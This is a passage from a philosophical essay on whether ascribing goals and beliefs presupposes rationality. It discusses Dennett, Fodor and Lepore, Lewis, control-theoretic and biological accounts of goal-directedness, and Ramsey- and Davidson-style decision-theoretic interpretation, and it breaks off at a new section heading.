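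Dennett uses the Game of Life to connect simple physical systems to minds. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. An observer could predict what such an arrangement will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or she could treat it as a chess player and look for its best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Dennett thinks it saves just as much work with people. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could work it out from the photons and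 neurotransmitters.

On this view, beliefs are real even if the brain contains no separate item, such as a stored sentence, for each one. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but which physicists have good reason to take seriously.

He also allows that one person's behaviour can contain two such patterns. In his example, Brown and Jones have different interpretations of Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well over the years and treats his own failures as noise. Their predictions mostly agree but sometimes conflict, even about whether she will kill herself. If neither has the better record overall, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. He therefore rejects Davidson's comparison of such interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which never yield conflicting predictions. Millhouse (2021) has proposed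 a more strongly realist test, based on whether a short program could compute the interpretation of the physical system.

Rationality is not part of Dennett's test for a real pattern. If a creature reliably did whatever it believed would frustrate its desires, that rule would compress its behaviour as well as the usual rule compresses ours. So the test may show that attitudes are real, but Dennett needs his other arguments to show that the pattern must be rational. In *Real Patterns* he assumes that it is, borrowing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of an order that is there whenever people act with intentions.

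### Thermostats, animals and language

Dennett applies the strategy very widely. In one of his examples, a clam that believes there is danger about will keep its shell closed until it thinks the danger has passed. He even quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes settles for second best. He excludes the lectern in his lecture hall, because saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts nothing that the audience did not already know.

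The thermostat is Dennett's borderline case. We might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat, and with different attachments the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, some facts about geography and the job of buying its own fuel. The more they add, the fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes, and the stronger the case for saying that its states are about the temperature of the room. Dennett (1993) says in *Back from the Drawing Board* that we call a thermostat an intentional system for the same reason we call zero a number, which is that leaving it out would make for worse boundaries.

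Davidson thought that only creatures with a language can have beliefs, which would exclude dogs as well as the thermostat and the clam. Dennett holds that language makes attitudes more specific but does not create them. It is hard to see how a creature without language could want a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy. Speech can also make people's attitudes seem more precise than they are, because people often have to say something more definite than anything they had in mind. Dennett therefore treats beliefs that match a particular sentence as a special case and a poor model for other beliefs. If he is right about animals, the rational pattern needed for having goals may be as simple as finding food and avoiding cats.

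In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Jonathan Bennett agrees with most of this but wants a principled way of excluding thermostats. He proposes a "unity condition", on which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, a single link between stimulus and response covers every case, so beliefs and desires add nothing. The same is true of a thermostat. Another animal might run, swim, climb or kill, depending on what it smells or hears, and what these episodes have in common is that each is a way of getting food.

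In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) answers that this too is a matter of degree. What one theorist considers a unifying concept, another may consider shorthand for a list of simple reflexes. Bennett had already accepted that there are degrees, but noted that some things can still not qualify at all. That seems right, and it gives a better reason for excluding thermostats than the intuition that they don't really believe anything. But the condition does not remove rationality from the account. Bennett thinks it is true by definition that we should take an animal to do what it thinks will get it what it wants, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

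### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Fodor and Lepore reject both of Dennett's arguments. They begin by separating four principles that one might have in mind in saying that ascription assumes rationality:

- The truth principle: ascriptions must represent a creature's beliefs as mostly true by the interpreter's lights.
- The coherence principle: they must represent its beliefs as mostly coherent, again by the interpreter's lights.
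- The closure principle: if they represent it as believing something, they must represent it as believing everything that follows.
- The probity principle: a creature with attitudes must mostly want what would be good for it.

They take Dennett to accept the first, second and fourth, and to accept closure as an idealisation. Closure is by far the most demanding of the four, because someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic does not believe every theorem that follows from them, however coherent she is.

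They also consider the view that an interpreter should ascribe whatever attitudes she would have in the creature's place. They treat this as the view that John believes it is raining if he is in a state that would normally make the interpreter say that it is raining. They object that people can have beliefs their interpreter could not express. For example, a three-year-old who overhears his father discussing the analytic/synthetic distinction can rightly think that his father has beliefs about it, even though the child could not say what they are.

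They object to the evolutionary argument because natural selection can preserve useless traits and true beliefs may not always have the advantage over false ones. Sheep are stupid and are products of selection, but it does not follow that selection favoured their stupidity. A deeper problem is that the truth principle is supposed to hold necessarily of anything with beliefs, whereas selection for true beliefs would be a fact about the history of certain species. Bennett adds that people ascribed beliefs for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

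Dennett could appeal to his claim that a system of mostly false states would not count as a belief system. Fodor and Lepore introduced belief-like "shmeliefs" to challenge this claim. They add that natural selection might make shmeliefs mostly true as well, which would make it hard to discover whether people have shmeliefs or beliefs.

They have two replies to the argument from prediction. The first is that prediction requires only partial coherence. If people who believe *p* and believe that *p* implies *q* went on to believe *q* only 87 per cent of the time, knowing the first two beliefs would still help us to predict the third. Ascription would then rest on a true generalisation about how coherent people are, and we would not need to pretend that they are perfectly rational.

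Some successful predictions do not seem to assume rationality at all. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, his opponent can predict that he will do it again without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Everyone can predict that the moon will look larger to Smith when he sees it on the horizon, though psychologists disagree about the cause. A customer can predict that the newsboy will bring tomorrow's paper because he intends to and people generally do what they intend, without working out whether delivering papers is rational for him. If there is a law that anyone in one mental state comes to be in another, we can use it to make predictions whether or not the transition is rational. Given such laws, "people are free to be as crazy as they like" and others could still predict what they will do.

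### Dennett's answers

In the 1993 volume *Dennett and His Critics*, Dennett replies to an objection that, on his view, creatures do not strictly have any beliefs, so beliefs cannot have helped them to survive. He answers that, by the same reasoning, a low centre of gravity could not help a sailing boat stay upright. This is a good reply, because something abstract can still be part of a true explanation of why the boat did not capsize.

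Dennett is less successful in defending the argument from evolution. He says he meant his remarks about nature's purposes to explain his view, not prove it, and that biologists also have to interpret when they say what an organ is for. But if claims about biological function involve interpretation, they cannot independently support the truth principle. Evolution gives some reason to expect the strategy to work on animals, but it does not show that anything with beliefs must have mostly true ones.

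Dennett's reply to the 87 per cent figure is much stronger. To get such a figure, researchers would have to establish that someone believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q*, and then check separately whether she believes *q*. Dennett imagines giving people a 999-page true-false questionnaire, on which they mark 13 per cent of the relevant conclusions false. If someone persists in such answers after the researchers have gone over the sentences with her, that is excellent evidence that she never understood them, and so did not hold the first two beliefs either. Looking inside her head would not help, because even if the researchers found the sentences written there, they would have to see whether the sentences worked together as beliefs do to decide whether she believed them or had just memorised them.

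This shows that nobody can measure a person's coherence without already assuming some, but not that researchers must assume perfect coherence or could never find particular lapses in someone who is otherwise mostly coherent. Fodor and Lepore are therefore right about closure. Partial coherence is enough for prediction and for Dennett's own procedure, which starts from an ideal and revises downwards.

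Dennett admits to begging the question about laws of psychology, because he had thought the idea of such laws too obviously mistaken to need an argument. He then gives the example that anyone who believes that five is greater than three also believes that three is less than five. This hardly looks like a discovery, since we would not credit her with the first belief if she lacked the second. A law with no such rational connection might be that everyone who wants to go to Paris thinks candy is a better Valentine's Day present than flowers. Dennett has never seen a plausible law of this second kind, which is some evidence that there are none, but not proof.

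The newsboy fits Dennett's view better than Fodor and Lepore suggest. The generalisation that people do what they intend resembles the one about five and three, because we would hardly call a state an intention if it had no tendency to produce the intended act. The chess player also needs a rational background. Unless we assume that he knows how the pieces move and wants to win, we have no reason to say he has fallen for a trap rather than that he is giving his pieces away. Fodor and Lepore asked for an argument that this background is necessary, and the questionnaire provides one.

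The moon illusion is harder for Dennett to explain away. He says it reflects the design of the visual system, as the chess player's weakness reflects a bias in how he searches for moves. That may explain why the illusion occurs, but the prediction is still about how something looks to Smith, and it does not depend on his being rational. However, how something looks is not a belief, let alone a goal. Most people who see a huge moon on the horizon do not think it has grown. Davidson likewise accepted that there are good scientific laws about how intense a stimulus feels, while denying that there are precise laws about beliefs and intentions. To extend their objection to goals, Fodor and Lepore would need a law by which some desire reliably leads to something with no rational connection to it. They would also need a way to identify that desire without relying on its rational connections to anything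 else.

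## Accounts of goals that use no rationality norms

Fodor thought that a desire is a real state inside a creature, with a content and its own causes and effects. Other theorists explain goals by how a system corrects its course, or by what natural selection shaped it to do. All of them hope to explain what makes it true that Ana wants tea without saying that she ought to think or choose in any particular way.

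### Goals as inner causes

For Fodor, wanting tea is a relation to a mental representation, which is something like a sentence in the head that means "I have tea". He stipulated that a scientific psychology would vindicate beliefs and desires if it found states that have contents the world can match or fail to match, that have causal powers, and that largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology.

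On a causal theory of content, a symbol in Ana's head means tea because tea causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes what Fodor called the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head cause a symbol, why does it mean "dog" rather than "dog or blow to the head"? A coffee tin in poor light may also trigger Ana's symbol for tea. If the symbol therefore meant "tea or coffee in poor light", she could never mistake coffee for tea.

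Fodor's solution was that one causal connection depends on the other, but not the reverse. Coffee tins trigger the symbol only because tea does, whereas tea would trigger it even if coffee tins never did. This allows for error without requiring that most of Ana's beliefs be true or consistent.

But it does not explain what makes a state a desire. The same inner sentence would serve for Ana's belief that she has tea and her desire to have it, so Fodor has to distinguish the two states by what they do. Perception and inference typically produce beliefs, and desires combine with beliefs to produce action. One of the everyday generalisations that must be largely true is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. So on Fodor's view, a creature with desires will tend to take the means to its ends. He can call this a causal law with no "ought" in it, but his account can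 hardly omit it.

Functionalists define the attitudes entirely by their roles. They collect everyday generalisations, such as that people who see rain usually believe it is raining, and that people who want to stay dry and think an umbrella will help usually take one. They then replace "believe" and "want" with variables, and say that Ana has beliefs and desires if she has states that are related to each other, to her senses and to her movements as the generalisations describe. This defines belief and desire together, so neither has to be defined before the other. The states could be patterns of neurons in one creature and electrical circuits in another.

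### Lewis's rationalisation principle

The American philosopher David Lewis worked out a view of this kind in detail. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, a title Davidson also used, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis used this interpreter only to dramatise the question of how the physical facts make it the case that Karl has the attitudes he has. He was not asking how anyone could find those attitudes out, so Ellis's objection to Davidson, that what we must assume to know a mind may not be needed to have one, does not apply to Lewis.

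Lewis thought that common sense contains a theory of persons and that this theory defines belief and desire. A set of states counts as a person's beliefs and desires if it more or less fits the theory's principles. He listed six principles: four about language, a principle of charity, and the Rationalization Principle.

His principle of charity allows Karl to disagree with us, but it requires that some common method of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, some common set of basic values should yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects people. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

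The Rationalization Principle says that Karl's attitudes must give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Suppose we list the things he could do at a certain moment, so that he must do exactly one of them. The expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *V*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, *P* is how likely Karl thinks each state is if he does *a*, and *V* is how much he would value the result. The beliefs and desires we ascribe should give the highest expected utility, or a joint highest, to what he actually does. They must also be coherent enough for the comparison to make sense.

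In Ana's case, we had to assume that she takes the option that is better given what she believes and wants. Lewis builds that assumption into the definition of believing and wanting. He denies that this relies on specialist science, because he considers decision theory a systematic statement of platitudes that everyone already accepts. So Lewis, whose functionalist account is the best developed, accepts the coherence claim without appealing to an interpreter. Although he writes of what Karl "ought" to believe, his improved version of charity and his formula for rationalisation can both be stated without that word.

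The requirement is also loose, in that an assignment need not fit perfectly. Lewis mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief, for which no assignment does and several compromises may be equally good. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were a unique being. If a state counts as a desire because of the role it typically plays in people generally, it could be a desire in Karl even though it plays that role badly in him. Functionalists could then allow for a very irrational individual, provided that most of his kind are not like him.

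### Goals as patterns of control

A different tradition began with machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow sought a concept of purpose that applied equally to machines and animals. They held that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose built into how it works, but that a clock and a gun do not. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. They called behaviour "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the system uses signals from the goal to measure its error and acts to reduce it.

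Suppose a wheeled machine steers towards a lamp. At each step it measures the error, which is the angle between its heading and the lamp, and turns towards the lamp by *k* times that angle. An error of *e* before the turn becomes (1 − *k*)*e* after it. If the lamp starts 40 degrees to the right and *k* is 0.5, the machine turns 20 degrees, and the error falls to 20, then 10, then 5. If somebody then moves the lamp another 30 degrees to the right, the error jumps to 35 degrees, the machine turns 17.5, and the error shrinks again. This explanation of how the machine finds the lamp doesn't mention beliefs, desires or rationality.

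If *k* is 2.5, the same design fails. The machine turns 100 degrees and ends up pointing 60 degrees past the lamp. Its next turn leaves it 90 degrees off on the first side, and the turn after that leaves it 135 degrees off on the other. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine like this and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

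Feedback during the movement is not essential to every purpose. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the strike once it has begun, so Rosenblueth and colleagues counted this as purposeful but not teleological. Later writers, including Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, described the pattern of behaviour in more general terms. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises their approach with two properties:

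- Plasticity: the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- Persistence: when something within a certain range disturbs the system, it makes changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A falcon that finds prey from anywhere in a field, and changes course when the prey runs, has both. So does Nagel's example, the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and if it sweats, its muscles release some. The designer's intentions do not matter on this view either, so a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer did not want that.

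### The empty mouse hole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to accounts that infer a goal from a record of reaching it. He gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mouse hole when there is no mouse. The cat reaches nothing, and its crouching is as consistent with wanting a bird as with wanting a mouse. The machine that swings ever more wildly past the lamp raises the same problem, because it seems to seek something it never reaches.

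One way to identify the goal of a cat crouching by a mouse hole is to consider what it would do if a mouse came out. It would chase the mouse. But as Scheffler pointed out, the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it is not crouching there for cream. Its response to the mouse may therefore show something it likes without showing why it is crouching now. It is better evidence if the cat would leave when somebody blocked the hole, as a cat waiting for a mouse presumably would. But the cat might still want cream and think that cream comes out of mouse holes.

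Tugby compares the difficulty to one about dispositions such as fragility, where philosophers have tried for decades to say what a fragile thing would do if struck. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but whenever one appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. A defender of the account can specify that the cat's psychological and physical state stays the same long enough for it to act. But a bird of prey might try to kill and always misjudge its strike, so that it only wounds. Both what it does and what it would do then suggest that its goal is to wound.

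Adding "if nothing got in the way" does not help unless someone can say what counts as getting in the way. Nobody could list every possible obstacle. And if an obstacle is just anything that stops the outcome, the account amounts only to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have shown that no such analysis could work. He suggests taking goal-directedness to be a real property that explains what a system would do, instead of defining it by what the system would do.

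Another option is to identify goals by a system's inner states. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha argues that behaviour is compatible with too many different goals, and that the most promising common feature of goal-directed systems is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. On this view, a cat is waiting for a mouse because something in it represents a mouse. This seems right about cats, but it no longer identifies goals from behaviour alone, and it is doubtful that very simple systems literally represent their goals.

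### Goals and resting places

Control accounts also imply that some things have goals when they don't. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side, and does so again whenever someone nudges it, so its behavior is plastic and persistent, but it has no goal. Nagel accepted that if such things counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be useless.

He tried to exclude them by requiring that the variables in the system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests several versions of this idea against a series of increasingly strange pendulums:

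- If the system must have at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes the length of the band and gravity pulls on the bob.
- If it must have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the water in the blood.

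Nagel later suggested that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is built, and not just from laws of nature. He had in mind the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. When somebody disconnects the governor, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, which stops returning to the bottom if somebody smashes the bowl. Adding complexity doesn't help either. Bedau describes a pendulum whose length varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

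Bedau concludes that the marble's movement serves no goal because it has no value. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would move in the same way, but its movement would be good for the animal and would serve a goal. By "good for" he means promoting the interests of something that can be better or worse off, as water does for a plant, rather than being morally right.

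This works well for organs, but less well for people, who can set out to do things that benefit nobody. It also resembles the principle Fodor and Lepore called probity, that a creature must mostly want what would be good for it. Bennett's unity condition could exclude the marble without mentioning value, since the same forces explain every return. But it would probably also exclude the homing torpedo, which the control theorists designed their account to include.

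### Goals as biological functions

A failing heart may not pump enough blood, but its function is still to pump blood. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains this by the heart's history. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why things of that kind kept being reproduced. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and leave offspring with hearts. A failing heart shares this history, so it has the same function as a healthy one.

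This deals with both problems for the control accounts. The marble has no history of selection. The bird that always wounds its prey does have one, and its ancestors survived because their strikes killed. Millikan extends the idea to the mind. On her view, a desire has the function of helping to bring about what is desired, and it keeps this function even if the creature never gets what it wants, like the cat at the empty hole.

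But a function is not always a goal. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day. An experimenter with artificial lights can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. This behaviour was probably useful to their ancestors because it helped them avoid predators, not because of the light itself. Accounts based on selection history also have trouble with anything that has no ancestors. If a perfect copy of a falcon formed by accident and hunted as falcons do, a control theorist could say that it had the goal of catching prey, but someone who relied on history alone could not.

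*Norms of Intentionality* accepts that functions bring in norms, since they set a standard of success and failure. In this sense a map of a town ought to match the town, though the map cannot do anything and has no duty to be accurate. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss had argued that if norms gave thoughts their content, people would have to be guided by those norms, and that to follow them they would already need thoughts with content. The paper answers that the norms of a function do not have to guide anyone. A belief may be as it ought to be, in this sense, just because it is true, even if the person who holds it reasoned terribly, so these are not rationality norms.

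### Norms from staying alive

Some theorists look for a source of norms in an organism's present activity. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by continually rebuilding its own membrane. It must also be an active source of its interaction with them, and it must regulate that interaction according to norms of its own.

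When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they are not actions because no norm applies to them. A bacterium that swims towards the chemicals it needs meets all three conditions. It has norms because it will fall apart unless it keeps repairing and feeding itself. It can fail to meet those norms, for example by not finding food, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

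Barandiaran and colleagues say that an organism "ought" to do certain things to continue existing. This can be read as shorthand for a conditional, such as that a bacterium will die if it does not find food. The conditional distinguishes success from failure, but it does not imply that anyone has a duty or a reason, and it does not require the bacterium to have consistent beliefs. One can doubt that a standard this minimal should be called a norm.

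Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that the definition still relies on normative notions and so does not fully explain agency in natural terms. They propose that an agent is a system that processes information and models its surroundings in preparation for further interaction. But their own proposal uses what they call a minimal notion of normativity, meaning only that the model informs what the system does next. The proposal is also so inclusive that they think a group of four electrons could have enough structure to qualify.

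Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, a team of philosophers and biologists, argue in *Mistakes in action* (2025) that success and failure are essential to goal-directedness. They want to describe norms of success and failure without referring to intentions, obligations or value judgements. Their main example is blood clotting. Blood should clot when a vessel is injured, but a clot in the wrong place can block an artery. The platelets that start a clot react to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries expose, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call this kind of cue a marker, and argue that mistakes and mimicry are possible because a marker for one thing can resemble a marker for another.

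Biologists also talk about organisms in a way that does assume rationality. In one of Okasha's examples, they explain why a mother rat kills a deformed pup by saying that she knows it will die and would rather not spend resources on it. This explanation treats the whole animal as if it were a rational agent whose goal is to survive and reproduce. Talking this way may help biologists find hypotheses even if no rat has ever had such a thought. It would then be an idealisation, like the frictionless plane, and would not show that rats must be rational to have goals. Okasha also warns that people readily see purposes where there are none. *Portia* spiders appear to plan detours around obstacles to reach their prey, but experiments have found that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

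### A false belief or an odd desire

The control accounts cover thermostats, torpedoes, kidneys and hunting falcons, but they do not distinguish between combinations of goal and belief that would lead to the same behaviour. When Ana opens the left-hand cupboard, she may want tea and think it is there, or she may be avoiding tea and think it is on the right. Similarly, if a torpedo follows a decoy, we could say that it mistakes the decoy for a ship or that it was only ever pursuing a certain noise, and the feedback would be the same in both cases.

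Norms of self-maintenance apply to every organism from bacteria up, at least where survival is concerned. They explain why a bacterium that swims towards a poison has failed, but they don't determine whether it mistook the poison for food or wanted the poison. They also don't determine whether Ana wants tea or cocoa, since she would survive on either. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for further norms that come from psychological and cultural life, but these would need a separate account.

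Accounts based on functions do better. *Norms of Intentionality* gives the example of Joe, who draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, and José, a city planner, who draws a plan of how he would like Eugene to be. By chance the two drawings are identical. Where they differ from the city, Joe has made a mistake but José has proposed a change, because the drawings are for different things. Likewise, a belief is supposed to match the world, and a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. This account covers any goal that a creature's inherited or learned mechanisms can produce, although it is harder to say how natural selection could give a function to a wish that none of Ana's ancestors had.

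Fodor's and Lewis's accounts cover the widest range of human goals, including useless and self-destructive ones. Fodor treats a false belief and an odd desire as different inner states. On Lewis's account, Ana's past evidence helps an interpreter decide between them. If she saw the tea go into the left-hand cupboard, the principle of charity supports attributing to her the belief that it is there.

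Okasha describes how the psychologist Anthony Dickinson separates what a rat wants from what it believes. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. If it keeps pressing, Dickinson concludes that it was pressing out of habit rather than to get the food. He also changes which action produces the food, to see whether the rat knows what its actions do. Okasha thinks this second test is too demanding for animals, but together the tests show how an experimenter can vary a want and a belief separately.

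They work only if a rat that wants food, and thinks the lever will deliver it, tends to press the lever. Without that assumption, a rat that kept pressing might be pursuing an outcome it dislikes. Fodor needs the same link between wanting, believing and acting for his everyday generalisations, and Lewis needs it for his Rationalization Principle. Both can describe the link as causal, with no "ought" involved. The descriptive accounts that can tell Ana's beliefs from her desires therefore give good reason to doubt the norm claim, but they still depend on a modest version of the coherence claim.

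## Whether choices alone can fix what an agent wants

The accounts that could distinguish Ana's beliefs from her desires all relied on some link between wanting, believing and acting. Decision theorists have made that link exact. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey showed how to use it to measure a person's beliefs and desires from her choices, without first knowing either. If choices can fix an agent's goals, Ramsey's method is the most promising way to do it, so its assumptions about the agent matter.

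### Two unknowns in every choice

Lewis's formula for expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results. The example of the two cupboards showed that a choice does not reveal either factor separately, even when Ana plainly wants tea. Suppose she opens the left-hand cupboard instead of taking a cup of coffee, and that tea is worth 100 to her and finding nothing is worth 0. She may think tea is 60 per cent likely and value coffee at 50, or think tea is only 30 per cent likely and value coffee at 20, since opening the cupboard has the higher expected utility in both cases.

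Ramsey's solution was to find one probability without knowing any utilities. He looked for a proposition that Ana thinks exactly as likely as not, and whose truth does not matter to her in itself. A coin's landing heads may do. Offer her two bets:

- tea if the coin lands heads, water if it lands tails;
- water if the coin lands heads, tea if it lands tails.

Let *h* be her probability for heads, and let *T* and *W* be the values of tea and water. If she is indifferent between the bets, then *hT* + (1 − *h*)*W* = *hW* + (1 − *h*)*T*, which simplifies to (2*h* − 1)(*T* − *W*) = 0. So if she cares whether she gets tea or water, *h* must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the general form of this derivation.

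The coin can now be used to measure how much Ana values each drink. Tea is set at 100 and water at 0, which are arbitrary choices like the fixed points of the Celsius scale. If Ana is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss for tea or water, coffee is worth 50. If she is indifferent between juice for certain and a coin toss for tea or coffee, juice is worth 75. More bets of this kind can divide the scale as finely as needed.

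Once we know Ana's values, we can work out her other probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent between juice for certain and a bet that pays tea if the tin is in the left-hand cupboard and water otherwise. Then 75 = 100*q*, so she thinks it 75 per cent likely that the tin is on the left.

This rules out the explanation that Ana opens the left-hand cupboard to avoid tea, which she thinks is in the right-hand one. If she were avoiding tea, she would choose water when offered the two directly, because her beliefs about the cupboards wouldn't affect that choice. But the method assumes that she takes whichever bet she expects to be better.

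### What the theorems prove

Later theorists turned Ramsey's sketch into full proofs. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. A uniqueness theorem shows how much those numbers can vary while still fitting the same preferences. In the version the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

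The axioms differ from one theorem to another, but most versions need something like these:

- Ordering. Ana can compare any two options, and her preferences are transitive. If she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no three numbers could represent this, since each would have to be larger than the next all the way round.
- Independence. If two bets pay the same when the coin lands tails, what they pay then makes no difference to which one she prefers. Otherwise the value of coffee might change from bet to bet, and a figure of 50 from one bet would be useless in another.
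- Continuity. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be outweighed.

The theorems also need a large supply of options, many of which nobody will ever offer. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) compares three of the theorems, which start from different kinds of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences between lotteries, Savage between acts, and Ethan Bolker between propositions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their probabilities already stated, so their theorem measures only utilities.

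These theorems prove only that Ana chooses as if she had the states that the numbers describe. Ramsey seems to have become more cautious about this. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up his psychological reading of the probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

The uniqueness also holds only if a prize is worth the same however the coin lands. Suppose an interpreter says that Ana is 80 per cent sure of heads, but that any prize is worth only a quarter as much to her after heads as after tails. A prize of value *u* then contributes 0.8 × *u*/4 = 0.2*u* if it comes with heads, and 0.2*u* if it comes with tails. She will therefore treat every bet on this coin exactly as would someone who thinks it is fair and does not care how it lands. Nobody can test the difference by letting her choose between tea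 after heads and tea after tails, because she cannot choose how the coin lands. Ramsey avoided the problem by requiring a proposition whose truth does not matter in itself to the agent, but Ana's bets alone cannot show that any proposition is like that for her.

### Davidson's extension to sentences

Ramsey's experimenter also has to describe the bets, and he assumes that Ana understands the descriptions as he does. Davidson wanted a theory that didn't assume knowledge of her beliefs, her desires or the meanings of her words. In his Unified Theory, the evidence is which of two sentences she would rather have true. An interpreter could in principle know this without understanding either sentence.

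Bets are no use at this stage, since nobody can tell that a sentence describes a bet until he has interpreted it. Davidson therefore turned to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory does without them. For Jeffrey, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Something bound to be true, such as "either there is tea or there isn't", is no news at all, and Jeffrey gives it the value 0. For any sentence *s*, then,

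P(*s*) × des(*s*) + P(not-*s*) × des(not-*s*) = 0.

Suppose "there is tea in the house" has a desirability of 20 for Ana and its negation has −60. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel only if the probability of tea is 0.75, since 0.75 × 20 = 15 and 0.25 × −60 = −15. If the figures were 60 and −20, the probability would have to be 0.25, because good news is worth more to Ana the less she expects it.

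The equation also implies that a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than no news, or both worse, because two numbers with the same sign cannot average to zero. Davidson used this to identify the first words of an unknown language. He looked for a connective that means "not both", since one can define all the other connectives of basic logic from it. For example, "not both *s* and *s*" amounts to "not *s*", and "not both *A* and not-*A*" is always true.

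If Ana's language joins sentences with the word "blik", the interpreter can take some sentence *A* and build the compound "*A* blik (*A* blik *A*)". If "blik" means "not both", this compound is always true, and "*s* blik *s*" is the negation of *s*. So whenever Ana ranks *s* above the compound, she should rank "*s* blik *s*" no higher than the compound, and whenever she ranks *s* below it, she should rank "*s* blik *s*" no lower. If "blik" meant "and", the compound would mean *A* and "*s* blik *s*" would mean *s*, so this pattern would fail if she preferred any *s* to *A*. Davidson argued that if the pattern holds for all her sentences, and she is not indifferent among them, the only reading of "blik" as a logical connective that fits is "not both".

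Once the interpreter has identified the connectives, he can use Jeffrey's method to work out how probable and how desirable Ana finds every sentence. He then identifies words such as "all", "some" and "is the same as" from patterns in what she holds true. He interprets other words by matching her sentences to what is happening around her, as in radical interpretation. More theoretical words depend on what she treats as evidence for what, which he can see from how her confidence in one sentence varies with her confidence in another. This stage of interpretation relies on the principle of charity.

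Jeffrey's theory gives less definite results than Savage's because it allows more than one set of probabilities, and a wider range of utilities, for the same preferences. Davidson accepted this as the kind of leeway one should expect in interpreting speech.

He also thought that an interpreter who had misidentified preference itself would soon find out, because the theory would "yield nothing intelligible". That is plausible for most mistakes but not for a complete reversal. Suppose the interpreter takes every sign that Ana prefers *s* to *t* as a sign that she prefers *t* to *s*. The values 20 and −60 become −20 and 60, which still balance at a probability of 0.75. A sentence and its negation still fall on opposite sides of zero, so "blik" still passes the test. The interpreter gets the logic and the probabilities right but all of Ana's desires backwards, and he cannot detect the error from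 the axioms.

### A planner and its opposite

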